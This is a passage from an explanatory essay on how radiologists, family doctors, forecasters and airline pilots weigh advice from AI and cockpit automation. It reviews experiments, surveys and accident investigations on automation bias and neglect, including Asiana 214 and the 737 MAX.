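Agarwal and colleagues ran such an experiment with 227 radiologists, most of whom they recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers separately varied whether they also saw an AI's probability for each disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and lab results. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only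 the X-ray.

These radiologists probably knew more about the tool than most users do. Before the experiment, they read how its developers built it and how it compared with other radiologists, looked at its output for 50 example patients, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

For each patient, they estimated the probability of each disease and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart, scored against the judgments of the panel of five specialists described earlier.

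### An accurate tool and no average gain

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher estimated probability of having it than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and the AI scored 0.85. The best possible combination of its output and a radiologist's judgement would have scored 0.88.

Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates towards them, and the average gap between the two shrank by 18%. But on average, their estimates came no closer to the panel's diagnosis. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they evidently could use extra information, and the AI lacked some of what they knew. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

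Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, but got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of disease at 25% and the AI puts it at 3%. Moving only part of the way towards 3% still improves her estimate. An output of 40% looks like a warning because it is higher than most patients' results, but it may reflect a shadow that she has already taken into account. For outputs between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a correct calculation would have lowered them.

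This is signal dependence neglect, and Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by how it would affect each one. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1. The average error was about 0.22.

| A doctor who forgets the shared evidence would move | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI | Change if combined correctly |
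|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| The right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The changes in the last column add up to a reduction of about 0.08, roughly a third of the average error, so the radiologists missed a large benefit.

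The AI also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure on their own and harm those who had been confident that a disease was absent. This result is a little less certain, because some of the pattern could appear even with a useless tool. Anyone who reads the same image twice will give slightly different answers, and a confident, correct reading has more room to get worse than to get better. Sorting cases by the AI's output avoids this problem.

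### Dividing the cases

If advice helps on some cases and harms on others, a hospital could show it only where it helps. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for using the AI's output to decide who should read each X-ray for cloudy areas in the lungs. They assumed that the AI costs nothing to run and a radiologist costs $10 per patient.

When the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, radiologists did better with it than without it. The AI did better still alone, because radiologists adjusted their assessments only part of the way towards its own. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without it. A radiologist using the AI was therefore the best choice in few cases, and using it saved no time.

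The right division of X-rays between radiologists and the AI depends on how much harm a missed disease does. If a hospital values that harm at less than $100, the AI alone should read almost all the X-rays. Even if the hospital values it extremely highly, a radiologist should read only about 51% of them, and she should read most of those without seeing the AI's output. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would share many more cases with the AI.

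The calculation treats one finding at a time, although a real X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read the cases they receive just as they did in the experiment. But radiologists who know that the AI passes on only its uncertain cases can tell that it was uncertain about the ones they receive, and might read those images differently.

Such a policy would still require knowledge of the tool. Whoever sets the cutoffs has to know that a low probability from this AI really means a healthy patient on this hospital's scanners and with the current version of the software. The radiologist could no longer notice if it didn't, because she would never see those X-rays.

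### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, so a hospital might prefer to choose which radiologists use it instead of which cases it is used for. In 2024, Yu and colleagues looked for ways to predict who would gain, using 140 of the radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools were not reliable predictors, either separately or combined in one model. Radiologists' accuracy without the AI was also a poor predictor.

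Yu and colleagues used one set of patients to measure each radiologist's skill and another to measure how much the AI helped her. If they had used the same patients for both, a radiologist who made an unlucky mistake without the AI would have looked both less skilled and more helped by it. When they also ran the analysis that way, they found a strong but spurious link between low skill and large gains. Other studies that find AI helps weaker professionals most may have the same flaw, unless they also measured skill and gains on separate cases.

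*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion using all 227 radiologists. Martin also worked on the experiment on guessing ages from photographs, and measured calibration the same way in both. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation more accurate without the AI gained 0.69 percentage points less from it. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more.

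These differences are small, but so was the average gain, from 90.1% to 90.6% accuracy on Martin's measure. That measure turns each probability into a yes or no and covers 15 findings, many so rare that "no" is nearly always right. The analysis also helps explain why skill alone predicted so little. More accurate radiologists had less room to improve, but they also tended to be better calibrated and so made better use of the advice, and these two tendencies partly offset each other.

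The evidence that better-calibrated people benefit more from AI is not especially strong. Martin found associations, which don't show that training people to be better calibrated would make the AI more useful to them. The associations ran in the same direction among 140 radiologists from a list meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample, but there they could easily be due to chance. Still, it seems plausible that someone who knows when her own readings are unreliable will know when to listen to a second opinion, even if she has no special knowledge of the tool giving it.

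### The same accuracy under two names

The radiologists had to infer how reliable each AI output was. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, instead told doctors how accurate the advice was. They gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics work if bacteria are the cause, but other conditions produce similar symptoms, and a laboratory test for bacteria takes two to four days. Doctors therefore often rely on a dipstick, a quick but rather inaccurate urine test.

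Each doctor estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. Some doctors saw results labelled as a dipstick test, and others saw them labelled as a hypothetical AI tool's prediction. The researchers told both groups that their test detects 80% of infections and gives a negative result for 60% of uninfected patients.

These figures mean that a positive result is twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones (80% against 40%), while a negative result is a third as common (20% against 60%). A negative result is therefore the stronger evidence. For a doctor who starts at 50%, the average weights that the researchers estimated for each group imply these second estimates:

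| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 67% | 25% |
| Doctors told it was a dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Doctors told it was an AI | 65% | 35% |

The doctors were almost exactly right with the dipstick, but they treated positive and negative results from the AI as equally informative. Across all cases, the AI label reduced the average change in their estimates by 41%, from 18.5 percentage points to about 11.

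Much of this reduction came from doctors who hardly used the AI. About 34% of the AI group changed their estimates by less than three points for most of their patients, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. These doctors tended to work in clinics that held more consultations by phone and fewer by email or video, but they didn't differ noticeably from the others in age, familiarity with generative AI or quality of prescribing. In their comments, they were more likely to express general distrust of the tool or complain that they couldn't see how it worked. Doctors who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but they still gave its negative results too little weight.

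Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative result if it came from the AI.

The dipstick group shows that professionals can know a tool well. Before the researchers gave them any figures, the doctors estimated on average that a dipstick detects 76% of infections and clears 50% of uninfected patients. The true figures are 81% and 58%, according to Danish research. Medical training also teaches doctors that a negative dipstick is good for ruling out an infection. But they didn't apply this lesson to an AI with the same stated accuracy, so they seem to have learned it as a fact about the dipstick rather than about tests in general.

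The doctors may have had good reasons to discount the AI. They could compare the dipstick's figures with years of experience, but they had only the researchers' word for the AI's. Huang and colleagues point out that doctors changed their judgments more when the stated accuracy was higher, so they were paying attention to the numbers, but they may not have fully believed them. The AI also drew on patients' medical records, and the doctors had already read about each patient's illnesses and medicines. A doctor who allowed for this overlap would have had a reason to respond less to the AI's advice.

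A later part of the experiment suggests that few doctors were reasoning this way. They assessed three more patients with both the AI and dipstick results in front of them. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, with a reminder on every screen, and told others that it had not. The first group's estimates should have moved 7.3 points less than the second group's, but they moved by almost the same amount. Among otherwise similar cases, prescriptions nearly doubled when a positive dipstick appeared beside a positive AI result that already included it. So doctors who had given too little weight to the AI result alone gave too much weight to a positive AI result and a positive dipstick together.

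### Experts who discount everyone

The Danish doctors distrusted one source of advice, but an earlier experiment by Logg et al. (2019) suggests that experts may discount advice from any source. The researchers compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions: a man's weight, Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyber attack, and whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and then made a second estimate. Everyone received the same advice, which the researchers attributed to either people or an algorithm.

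Members of the public moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals moved very little in either case. With advice from people, the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, but with advice from an algorithm the professionals did worse than the public.

This is weaker evidence against the professionals than it sounds, because accuracy depended on only three forecasts. The advice was good on Tesla, but it gave the sanctions only a 12% chance, and they happened. Over the three questions, the advice had an average error of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is worse than the 0.5 someone would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The professionals could hardly have known this in advance, but it makes the experiment a poor test of whether ignoring the advice was a mistake. The professionals also weren't full-time forecasters. When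 asked to rate how often their job required predictions, from 1 to 7, they averaged 3.7, compared with 2.3 for the public.

Another of Logg et al.'s experiments, with 403 members of the public, suggests why professionals might resist advice. When participants chose which estimate to base a bonus on, 88% chose an algorithm's over a stranger's, but only 66% chose an algorithm's over their own. People trust their own judgement more than other people's, and professionals often have better reason to than the public does.

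### Too little trust and too much in one person

A single habit can make professionals appear to trust tools too little in experiments with real advice and too much in experiments with planted errors. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree about 100 images, and the tool is right on 80 of them and the doctor on 20. She can't tell which are which, so she accepts the tool's answer half the time.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
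|---|---|---|
| She switches to the tool's answer | 40 | 10 |
| She keeps her own answer | 40 | 10 |

The expert followed half of the tool's errors, which looks like automation bias to a researcher who examines only those errors. Across all 100 images, however, she rejected 40 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones, which looks like automation neglect. She was right on 50 images, compared with 20 if she had ignored the tool and 80 if she had copied it.

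Similarly, the real radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, yet its worst mistakes still misled them. Yu and colleagues found that seeing the AI's probability reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points when it was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but increased their error by almost 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Misses that large were very rare, with 371 assessments compared with 176,130 in the group within 20 points. Experiments with planted errors make such cases common by design.

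The experiments differ in other ways that affect which mistake they can detect:

| Experiment | Errors in the advice | Participants gave | Researchers compared this with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | A real AI's own errors | A probability and a decision | A specialist panel and the best use of all the evidence |
| Huang and colleagues | 20% of infections missed, 40% of uninfected patients flagged (as stated) | A probability and a prescription | A correct calculation |
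| Logg et al. | Those of real forecasts | An estimate before and after advice | The advice and the outcome |
| Mammograms with invented advice | 12 of 40 suggestions | One category | The right category |
| Diagnosis with altered ChatGPT advice | Errors in three of six cases | Written diagnoses | Scores of doctors with unaltered advice |

Asking for a probability lets researchers detect smaller changes of mind than asking for a yes or no. A doctor who goes from 20% to 35% when she should have gone to 60% has used the advice too little, but a researcher who asked only for a yes or no would record "no" both times. Asking for an answer before showing the advice may also make people reluctant to change it. Huang and colleagues and Logg et al. both did this, while the mammogram experiment did not. But that reluctance can't fully explain why people underuse advice, since some of Agarwal and colleagues'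 radiologists read the same image with and without the AI at least two weeks apart and still gave the AI too little weight.

Error rates alone don't easily explain the results. By its stated figures, the Danish AI was less accurate than the invented mammogram system, and doctors who gave it only modest weight were often right. The researchers could still conclude that doctors used it too little because they compared the doctors with a calculation that already accounted for the AI's errors. The mammogram experiment did not account for its system's errors in this way.

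Case difficulty probably affects how much people rely on a tool by changing how sure they are of their own view. The least experienced mammogram readers rated their own skill far below the AI's accuracy, and they followed the AI most. The pilots and teachers in the planted-error experiments needed little skill to overrule the tool, so their errors look more like a failure to check. The Danish doctors couldn't check the result, because symptoms alone can't settle whether a patient has an infection. They could only decide how much to believe it, and a third didn't believe it at all. None of these experiments varied difficulty while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation remains a guess.

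Money seems to matter less. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it did not significantly change how the AI affected them. The Danish doctors received a flat fee of 500 kroner (about $78) however well they did. Logg et al.'s professionals discounted the advice even though accurate forecasts could earn them extra entries in a raffle for an iPad. No patient's health depended on any of these answers, though, and a bonus does little to reproduce the fear of missing a disease.

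The Danish doctors also used their AI only once and never learned whether it had been right. Huang and colleagues mention early work by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists reading lung scans received feedback over time. The radiologists became more productive and rejected the AI's information less often, though they still rejected some of it.

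## Pilots' understanding of cockpit automation

Unlike the Danish doctors, airline pilots train on their automation for weeks, then use the same automation for thousands of hours and see for themselves where the plane goes. If long use were enough to teach professionals how a tool behaves, pilots should know theirs very well.

Much of the research concerns the *flight management system*, a set of computers that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots type in the route on a keyboard. For quick changes, they dial a new speed, heading or altitude into a simpler panel.

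### How a mode error happens

A *mode* is the rule the automation is currently following. In one mode an autopilot holds the plane at its present altitude, and in another it climbs or descends to a new one. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an aircraft on which pilots used the same small display to set either a descent angle or a descent speed. An error could go like this:

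1. The pilot wants to descend at an angle of 2.5 degrees.
2. The display is set to descent speed, and he doesn't notice.
3. He enters his number, which looks almost the same as the setting for 2,500 feet a minute.
4. The autopilot descends at 2,500 feet a minute.

At 140 knots a plane covers about 14,200 feet a minute, so the descent he wanted would have been

14,200 × tan 2.5° ≈ 620 feet a minute.

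The plane descends four times as fast as the pilot intended. From 3,000 feet, he has a little over a minute before it reaches the ground, instead of the nearly five he expected. Nothing has broken, and an alarm may not sound until the plane is close to the ground.

Automation can also change modes without a direct command, for example when the plane reaches a target altitude or flies too slowly. A pilot can then make a mode error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods think something similar contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target, probably without realising how close it was. Because it was so close, the selection activated a mode that idled the engines and kept up speed by descending. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

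### Pilots who could make the system work

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages matter less than the incidents the pilots described.

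One crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 and they never updated the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the plane flew on and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. After they started the descent, the computer put the plane into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. In another 54 reports, pilots described the system rejecting what they typed, because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software and each required a different data format.

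The researchers also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. Pilots learned the standard procedures quickly, but often as recipes. Some could describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal takeoff but couldn't apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

To test such gaps directly, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around problems that had come up in the earlier studies and asked questions during quiet moments. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most had trouble with these:

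| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 gave the right procedure at once |
| Predict the two main mode displays during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both |
| Leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's signals | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Say what happens if the signal for the descent path fails below 1,500 feet | 15% knew |

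The aborted takeoff shows how a small gap in pilots' knowledge could matter. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle moves the thrust levers to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it pushes them forward again. Above 64 knots, it leaves them where the pilot puts them. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the engines and brake, which would have been enough at a higher speed. When the researchers asked about the automatic throttle, three of the sixteen realised they had left out disconnecting it. One of the four pilots who answered correctly was following standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

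These pilots were describing an aborted takeoff rather than performing one. A pilot who felt the levers move forward under his hand might well have held them back, as two of the pilots suggested, but Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who didn't expect the movement would react in time.

In the survey, only 28% of pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft said they understood every feature, compared with 67% of those with more hours. Yet in the simulator, the experienced pilots clearly outperformed the trainees on only three of the knowledge tasks, though they were much less likely to enter a new target and forget to activate the mode that used it. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

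Sarter and Woods take this as a sign of overconfidence. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the pilots who answered the survey were not the ones who flew the simulator, and the researchers had chosen tasks they expected to be difficult. But their explanation is plausible. Experienced pilots stick to a few methods they know well, and when the keyboard gets complicated they switch to the simpler panel. This is sensible flying, but it also means they rarely find out what they have misunderstood.

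Both researchers later studied the Airbus A320, a more automated aircraft, by collecting pilots' accounts of surprises (published in 1997) and running full simulated flights. Pilots still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter write that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediate command, the user has gaps in understanding, and the displays give weak feedback. Crews usually noticed a problem from the plane's movement rather than from the mode displays. In the simulator, some pilots took several minutes to notice that the descent-path indicator had disappeared from a display they were looking at.

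### Counting mode errors

Concern about these problems grew after an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the crew and the autopilot had taken "conflicting actions". Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes the crash as the accident most often cited for drawing attention to mode confusion. According to the journalist David Learmount, a 1996 FAA report found that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what automation could do and how it worked.

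The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, revisited the subject for the FAA. It reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports from pilots and controllers. Mode selection errors appeared in seven of the accidents (27%). Manufacturers had simplified some displays since 1996, and some airlines had told pilots to call out every mode change, but the group judged these measures only partly successful. Sarter and Woods were both members, so its review isn't an entirely independent check on their earlier conclusions.

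Investigators found mode selection errors in 27% of a set of accidents chosen for their connection with controlling the flight path. That figure doesn't measure how often pilots make such errors or how dangerous the errors are. It would suggest that they are very dangerous if crews made one on only 1% of uneventful flights, but it would be no evidence that they cause accidents if crews made one on 27% of those flights. The voluntary reports can't establish how common the errors are either, since the group warns that how often people report a problem may not match how often it happens.

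Observers who sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights can help fill the gap. The group had summary data from 9,155 observed flights and more than 2,200 written accounts of crews whose use of automation was poor or outstanding. How pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings during the busy phases after takeoff and before landing. Some crews still became confused when they called out and cross-checked modes correctly. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what the automation would do next and had discussed it in more detail than their procedures required. They were using tool knowledge, which a pilot does not need just to read the current mode aloud.

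### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes an approach that was going badly before the automation became a problem. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain who was learning to fly the 777, and the instructor beside him had 12,000 flight hours, according to AOPA, a pilots' association.

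Five nautical miles from the runway, the plane was well above its proper path. The NTSB describes what happened next:

1. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode that flies the plane to whatever altitude the crew has set.
2. The set altitude was above the plane, so the plane began to climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. This put the automatic throttle into "hold", a mode in which it doesn't control airspeed.

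The plane then became too slow and too low. UPI's *NTSB* (2013) reports that the pilot told investigators he had believed the automatic throttle was "always working", even in hold. All three pilots in the cockpit said they had expected it to maintain their speed. Three experienced people offer much less protection against a mistake if all of them have learned the same wrong rule.

Investigators also asked the pilot whether he had been confident in his knowledge of the system before the crash, and he said he was "not so confident because he felt he should study more." So he had a fairly accurate idea of how well he knew the system in general, but still relied on a specific false belief.

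The NTSB, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed his belief partly to inadequate descriptions of these systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Asiana argued that the throttle should have been designed to maintain speed in hold mode, and KQED reports that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash.

Misunderstanding the throttle doesn't fully explain the accident. The crew could have read their airspeed from the instruments without knowing anything about modes, and the NTSB included their failure to monitor it in the probable cause. *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation to the board, describes the pilot flying as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". He seems to have lacked both flying skill and knowledge of the automation, so Asiana 214 is not a clean case of strong subject expertise combined with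 weak tool knowledge. Heavy use of automation may have weakened his flying skills by giving him less practice at flying by hand.

An investigation like this can establish how a mistake led to a crash in far more detail than an experiment usually can, but it can't show how many other 777 pilots believed the same thing about the throttle. A pilot who held the belief but never put the throttle into hold at a bad moment would have had no incident to report. Measuring how common the belief was would require questioning a representative sample of 777 pilots, much as Sarter and Woods questioned their 20.

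### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots at San Francisco misunderstood their automation, whereas in the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the regulator misjudged how pilots would respond to a fault in the automation. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people in total.

Both planes had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor reading was false. If the pilots countered the software with the switches on their control columns, it stopped, then pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

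Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if the motor that adjusts the tail ran when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise an emergency they already knew and switch off the motor. American accident investigators concluded in a 2019 safety report that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real failure, one pilot's control column also shook continuously and warnings about airspeed and altitude appeared. The accident crews had to make sense of all this at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

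A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. Boeing had asked to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed, though the officials who decided on training didn't know that Boeing had since extended the software to low speeds. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash concluded that the lack of guidance made it harder for crews to respond properly.

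The assumption about pilots held for some crews. A day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault on the same plane, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely after switching off the motor. But a safety assessment that relies on pilots to stop a failure is sound only if nearly all crews can manage it. Boeing and the FAA had sent out instructions on the fault before the Ethiopian crew's flight. That crew switched off the motor at one point but still lost control, so telling pilots about the fault was not enough to prevent a second crash.

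Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS worked far better than any airline pilot did. To judge whether it was safe, they also needed to know how people behave when they are surprised and several alarms go off at once, which is as much a question of psychology as of engineering. Twenty years earlier, Woods and Sarter had listed designers' typical reactions to evidence that pilots were having trouble with automation. One was that the system had "performed as designed", and another was that it made sense to its designers and some people just didn't understand it.

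### How pilots learn a tool's failures

Aviation has several ways to teach pilots about failures they would otherwise meet too rarely to learn from. A pilot may go a whole career without aborting a takeoff below 64 knots, but an instructor can set up the problem in a simulator in a few minutes and explain the pilot's mistake. This gives pilots the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for. Radiologists rarely have a comparable way to practise on a tool's worst errors.

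Pilots can only use a simulator to practise handling failures that somebody has thought to include. The 737 MAX pilots couldn't practise for a fault in software that neither their manuals nor their training mentioned.

Pilots also train for each type of aircraft separately, so airlines don't assume that a captain who knows an Airbus knows a Boeing 777. But there is never enough time to cover everything. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest while flying passengers. In a Boeing survey cited by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, 61% of pilots said they had repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on an aircraft. Only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately, and 62% said it took between three months and a year of flying to become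 comfortable with the system. The simulator study suggests that pilots can feel comfortable with the system without understanding it.

Incident reports let pilots learn from mistakes that others survived. The reports can include what a pilot intended and believed, which investigators often can't reconstruct after a fatal crash. Their main weakness is that people can report only what they noticed. A crew that misses a mode change and suffers no harm has nothing to report, which is one reason observers on ordinary flights are useful.

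The observers found that crews often skimped on checking the data they had entered into the flight management system. This rarely caused trouble because the systems were so reliable. Pilots therefore learned from ordinary flying that checks were a waste of time, which may help explain the results of the false engine-fire experiment. One airline called the problem a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious.

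## Hospital and court records of tools in use

Hospitals keep a record of every scan, unlike pilots, who report only the problems they notice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses such records to study how doctors diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at eight sites of an American hospital system. The sites began using an AI tool between 2019 and 2022, and 53,880 of the scans have AI results.

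The tool gives a yes or no answer. When it detects a clot, it displays an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area. Radiologists had usually opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the tool mostly served as a second opinion.

On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Because clots are rare, two readers who never saw each other's work would show a similar gap, so the gap doesn't by itself show that radiologists trusted the negative results more. Suppose that 10% of patients have a clot, that the radiologist and the tool each detect 90% of clots and clear 98% of healthy patients, and that their errors are independent. The radiologist would then agree with 97% of the tool's negative results and 75% of its positive ones.

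### Learning or deference

Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from seeing which flagged patients had clots. The fall would be an improvement if they began with the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found in their experiment. Or they may have developed automation bias and begun checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the tool to avoid liability for missed clots, whether or not the tool deserves that much trust.

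The rejection rates fit either story. Here are two invented hospitals, each with 100 positive findings a year:

| | Radiologists learn | Radiologists become too trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Real clots among the 100 findings | 88 | 70 |
| First year: 30 rejected | 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | 30 false alarms |
| Second year: 12 rejected | 12 false alarms | 12 false alarms |
| Mistakes in the first year | 18 missed clots | None |
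| Mistakes in the second year | None | 18 false alarms accepted |

We would need to know how many of the findings were real to tell these hospitals apart, but the records mainly contain the radiologists' conclusions. Published averages for similar tools don't help because they don't fit this tool's results. On average, those tools clear 86% of healthy patients, which at this hospital system would mean false alarms on more than 12% of all scans. The tool used there flagged only 10.7% of scans, including those with real clots.

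The fall might have causes besides a change in the radiologists' judgment. The yearly figures are averages across sites that started using the tool at different times, and the developer improved the interface over the same period.

We can't settle the question by comparing death rates before and after the AI was introduced either, because the later period included the Covid pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. The share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe as roughly unchanged.

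Second scans offer a partial check. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The reported percentages imply that radiologists had rejected the tool's positive finding for only 26 of them. On the second scan, the radiologist and the tool agreed that 17 of these patients had no clot and that eight had a clot. The eight scans with clots suggest that some of the rejected findings were real, although new clots could have formed in the meantime. The 17 scans without clots are consistent with correct rejections, but a small clot can also dissolve on its own.

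The opposite disagreement is even harder to interpret. Radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the tool's advice in 48 of the patients who returned. In 26 of them, neither the radiologist nor the tool found a clot on the second scan, so either the first diagnosis had been wrong or the treatment had worked.

Patients who have a second scan are also unusual, since doctors presumably order one when something worries them. The hospital used the same tool for both scans, so the radiologist and the tool could easily miss the same clot twice. 26 patients are also too few to show whether rejections became more accurate from the first year to the second. A better test would have specialists re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's answer or the original report.

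Radiologists still differed from one another. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the positive findings, while the 5% who rejected the most turned down about half or more. Some of this spread is probably due to chance. A radiologist reading the median of about five of these scans a month would see about seven positive findings a year. If everyone had the same 15% chance of rejecting each one, about a third would reject none of the seven and about 7% would reject three or more. A radiologist who sees only seven findings a year also has very few cases from which to learn how a tool fails.

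Radiologists' experience was not clearly related to how often they accepted the tool's findings. Those at least 21 years out of medical school accepted 81% of positive findings, and those six to ten years out accepted 87%, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists who rarely looked at the tool's highlighted image accepted 81%, as did those who looked at it most often, while one group in between accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked were bypassing the tool, while those who looked most often were finding reasons to reject its errors. If so, radiologists who ignore a tool and radiologists who check it carefully can have the same acceptance rate.

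### Mammograms in Sweden

A hospital can get good results from a tool even if its radiologists don't judge the tool well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software first assessed the images, then assigned the exams it rated riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

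Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) give the main results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

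Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

These figures imply that screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Most of the improvement in the first row therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer turning up later. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

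The software could improve screening by directing second readers to the exams most likely to show cancer. Suppose 1,000 exams include ten with cancer, and nine of those are among the 100 with the highest risk scores. If the hospital assigns a second reader to those 100, nine of the ten exams with cancer will be read twice. If it chose 100 exams at random, only about one would be. For this to work, whoever sets the cutoff has to know how reliable the scores are, but the radiologists don't.

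The trial measured the combined effect of the sorting, the software's help and the radiologists' own skill, so it can't show whether individual radiologists gave the software's suggestions the right weight.

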